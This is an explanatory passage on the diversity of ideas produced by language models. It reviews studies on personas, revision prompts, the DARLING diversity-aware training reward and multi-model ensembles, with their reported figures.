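A persona is a short description of a person whose point of view the model should adopt. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, used personas to try to stop sessions from starting in the same place. They compared GPT-4o with people recruited online, and excluded people who spent more than a tenth of their time away from the survey, in case they were consulting a chatbot. Each person or session gave ten ideas for a fitness product.

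The researchers used a language model to sort each idea by type of fitness, psychological need and form of product. These have nine, nine and ten categories respectively, giving 810 possible combinations. The researchers avoided embeddings because embeddings are sensitive to wording. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both suggested by a model, had a similarity of 0.71.

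In 99 sessions without personas, GPT-4o covered 89 combinations, while 99 people covered 208. Giving each session the persona of a different well-known fitness innovator raised the model's count to 164. Randomly chosen ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208, matching the people's count. The innovators were probably too alike, because text about one of them often mentions the others.

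The sessions' first ideas show what the personas changed. In random groups of ten, the first ideas covered this many different combinations:

| Source of the ten first ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no persona | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o with innovators as personas | 8.5 |
| People | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 9.5 |

However, adding a persona made each session narrower. A session with no persona added about 1.02 new categories per idea, almost exactly the same as a person. An ordinary persona reduced that to 0.88. Deng and colleagues call this fixation, a psychologists' term for getting stuck on an early idea. For example, a retired politician persona that starts with libraries might keep suggesting ideas about them.

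How much personas help also depends on how different they are from one another. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave sets of five personas to a single model, Gemma 4 31B, and asked it for alternative uses of objects. Random personas increased the region that the answers covered in embedding space by only 8.7%. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the personas that were least similar to the rest to make them even less similar, and selected five that were far apart. This set increased the region covered by 78.8%, while usefulness fell by only 5.1% and 98.5% of the answers were valid.

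Random personas did much better on prompts from Infinity-Chat, raising the Vendi Score from 1.39 to 2.17, while the specially evolved set raised it to 2.81. So the 8.7% is not a general estimate of what random personas can do. Five is also far fewer than the 99 in the fitness study.

For alternative uses, a prompt designed to bring out creative answers increased diversity more than any of the personas did. It scored about 5.2 for diversity, compared with 1.42 for the plain request and 2.53 for the evolved personas. But usefulness fell from 4.30 to about 3.4, a much larger drop than the personas caused. Combining the prompt with the personas raised diversity to 6.1 without lowering usefulness further.

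Combining the evolved personas with debate worked less well. On Infinity-Chat, Moon and colleagues got a Vendi Score of 1.56 from a debate method alone and 1.81 from debate with the personas. They present this as evidence that the two methods work well together, but the personas alone had scored 2.81.

### Combined prompts that beat people

To counter fixation, Deng and colleagues added a revision step. The model first wrote ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then expanded them into full ideas. People followed a similar procedure with short summaries. These are the results for 83 people or sessions in each condition, with 830 ideas each:

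| Source of the ideas | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 85 |
| GPT-4o with revision | 152 |
| People with revision | 184 |
| People | 196 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas and revision | 240 |

The combined prompts beat people by 22%. Revision helped the model but not the people, perhaps because people find it hard to stop thinking about an idea once they've had it. The conditions ranked in the same order when Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol generated the ideas.

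The same model covered 85 combinations or 240 depending on how the researchers asked, so the lower number reflects its default answers rather than everything it can produce. This is the best evidence against a fixed limit, and it counts against the claim that language models are incapable of human variety.

Personas don't make the answers to plainly worded requests more varied, though, and that variety may be shrinking. With no persona, the first ideas from ten sessions covered 8.7 of the 28 categories for GPT-4o and 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every idea has three categories, so ten identical ideas would score 3, which means the newer model was starting almost every session with much the same product. Raising GPT-4o's temperature did not close the gap with people either.

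The evidence that the model can produce more varied ideas than people is also limited. It covers one kind of product, and part of the model's lead comes from the format, because the sessions with revision produced all ten ideas at once and the plain sessions produced them one at a time. When the model revised its ideas one at a time, the combination was still the most varied, but by a smaller margin. Nobody measured the quality of the ideas, so a strange combination of categories counts as much as a promising one.

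For a uniqueness task, counting combinations isn't enough. The 830 ideas were spread over 240 combinations, an average of about 3.5 each, so most ideas shared a combination with at least one other. Two ideas in the same combination can still be different products, but the study doesn't show how many ideas occurred only once. Much of the variety also came from outside the model, because the researchers drew their personas at random from a collection of more than 200,000. Competitors who all used the same short list of personas could well end up with the same ideas again.

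### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can train models to give varied answers, so that users don't have to ask for variety. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer by itself, so an answer earns the same reward whether it is the first of its kind or the hundredth. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the paper whose classifier for mathematical solutions was discussed earlier, introduces DARLING (diversity-aware reinforcement learning), which changes this.

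During training, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a classifier decides which pairs are equivalent in meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Apart from some rescaling, the reward is:

reward = quality × diversity

In the set of seven "oak", two "maple" and one "baobab", each "oak" differs from three of the nine other answers, each "maple" from eight and "baobab" from all nine. If every answer has a quality of 1, the rewards are 0.33, 0.89 and 1, with an average of 0.51. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so it raises the probability of "maple" and "baobab" and lowers that of "oak". If the reward measured only quality, all ten answers would score the same and training would not push the model away from "oak".

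Multiplying the two scores also protects quality. The reply "rose" would be different from everything else in the group, but its quality is zero, so its reward is zero. Adding the scores would reward it just for being different.

Models trained with DARLING gave better and more novel answers than models trained for quality alone on five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing. On competition mathematics, they were more often right on the first attempt and more likely to find a correct solution at least once in many attempts. Variety during training seems to help a model find good answers that it would not otherwise have tried. But the method can only reward answers that the model produces during training, so if "baobab" never appears in a group, training won't make it more common.

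Other methods change preference training so that the model learns to prefer responses that are both rare and good. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that none of these methods is much use to people who depend on a closed model and can't retrain it.

### Wider models and different models

Most of these remedies widen the range of each model separately. This raises the number of distinct answers in a pool, but it doesn't justify using more than one model, since models with the same wide range do no better together than one of them asked repeatedly. DARLING compares a model's answers only with each other, so the reward doesn't stop two developers' models from covering the same set of answers. Temperature can't change which answer a model ranks first, and Verbalized Sampling lengthens each model's list without making the lists differ between models.

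Prompts that ask for originality also mostly increase the variety within each model's answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the poet prompt raised the effective rank of a single model's metaphors by 66% on average. The effective rank of the differences between models rose by 26%, and the average dissimilarity between models did not increase. Wenger and Kenett, however, found that bold instructions increased the distance between answers from different models. The two results are compatible, because answers from different models also get further apart when each model's answers spread out more around the same centre.

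Telling models to differ from a competitor has a more direct effect. In Ballestero and colleagues' naming game, the instruction sharply cut agreement both between different models and between two copies of one model. It increased the number of distinct answers slightly more for the copies, so the advantage of using two different models fell from 0.21 to 0.18 of a distinct answer per pair, based on the agreement rates.

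Giving each member of an ensemble a different persona or planned direction can make the members differ. This also works with copies of one model, which is what Deng and colleagues used. Their ten GPT-4o sessions with ordinary personas began with 9.5 different combinations out of a possible ten, so replacing some of those sessions with other companies' models could have added at most half a combination. More models would help only if they responded to the same persona in different ways, and neither Deng and colleagues nor Moon and colleagues tested this by pooling several models.

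Training can change a model's most common answers, and the change lasts without any special prompt. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 come from the same base model, yet Parikh found that their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 census categories. Much of v3.2's unusual score came from wider sampling, and the score shrank under greedy decoding. Even so, an ensemble needs models whose most common answers differ this often, and only a developer can make them.
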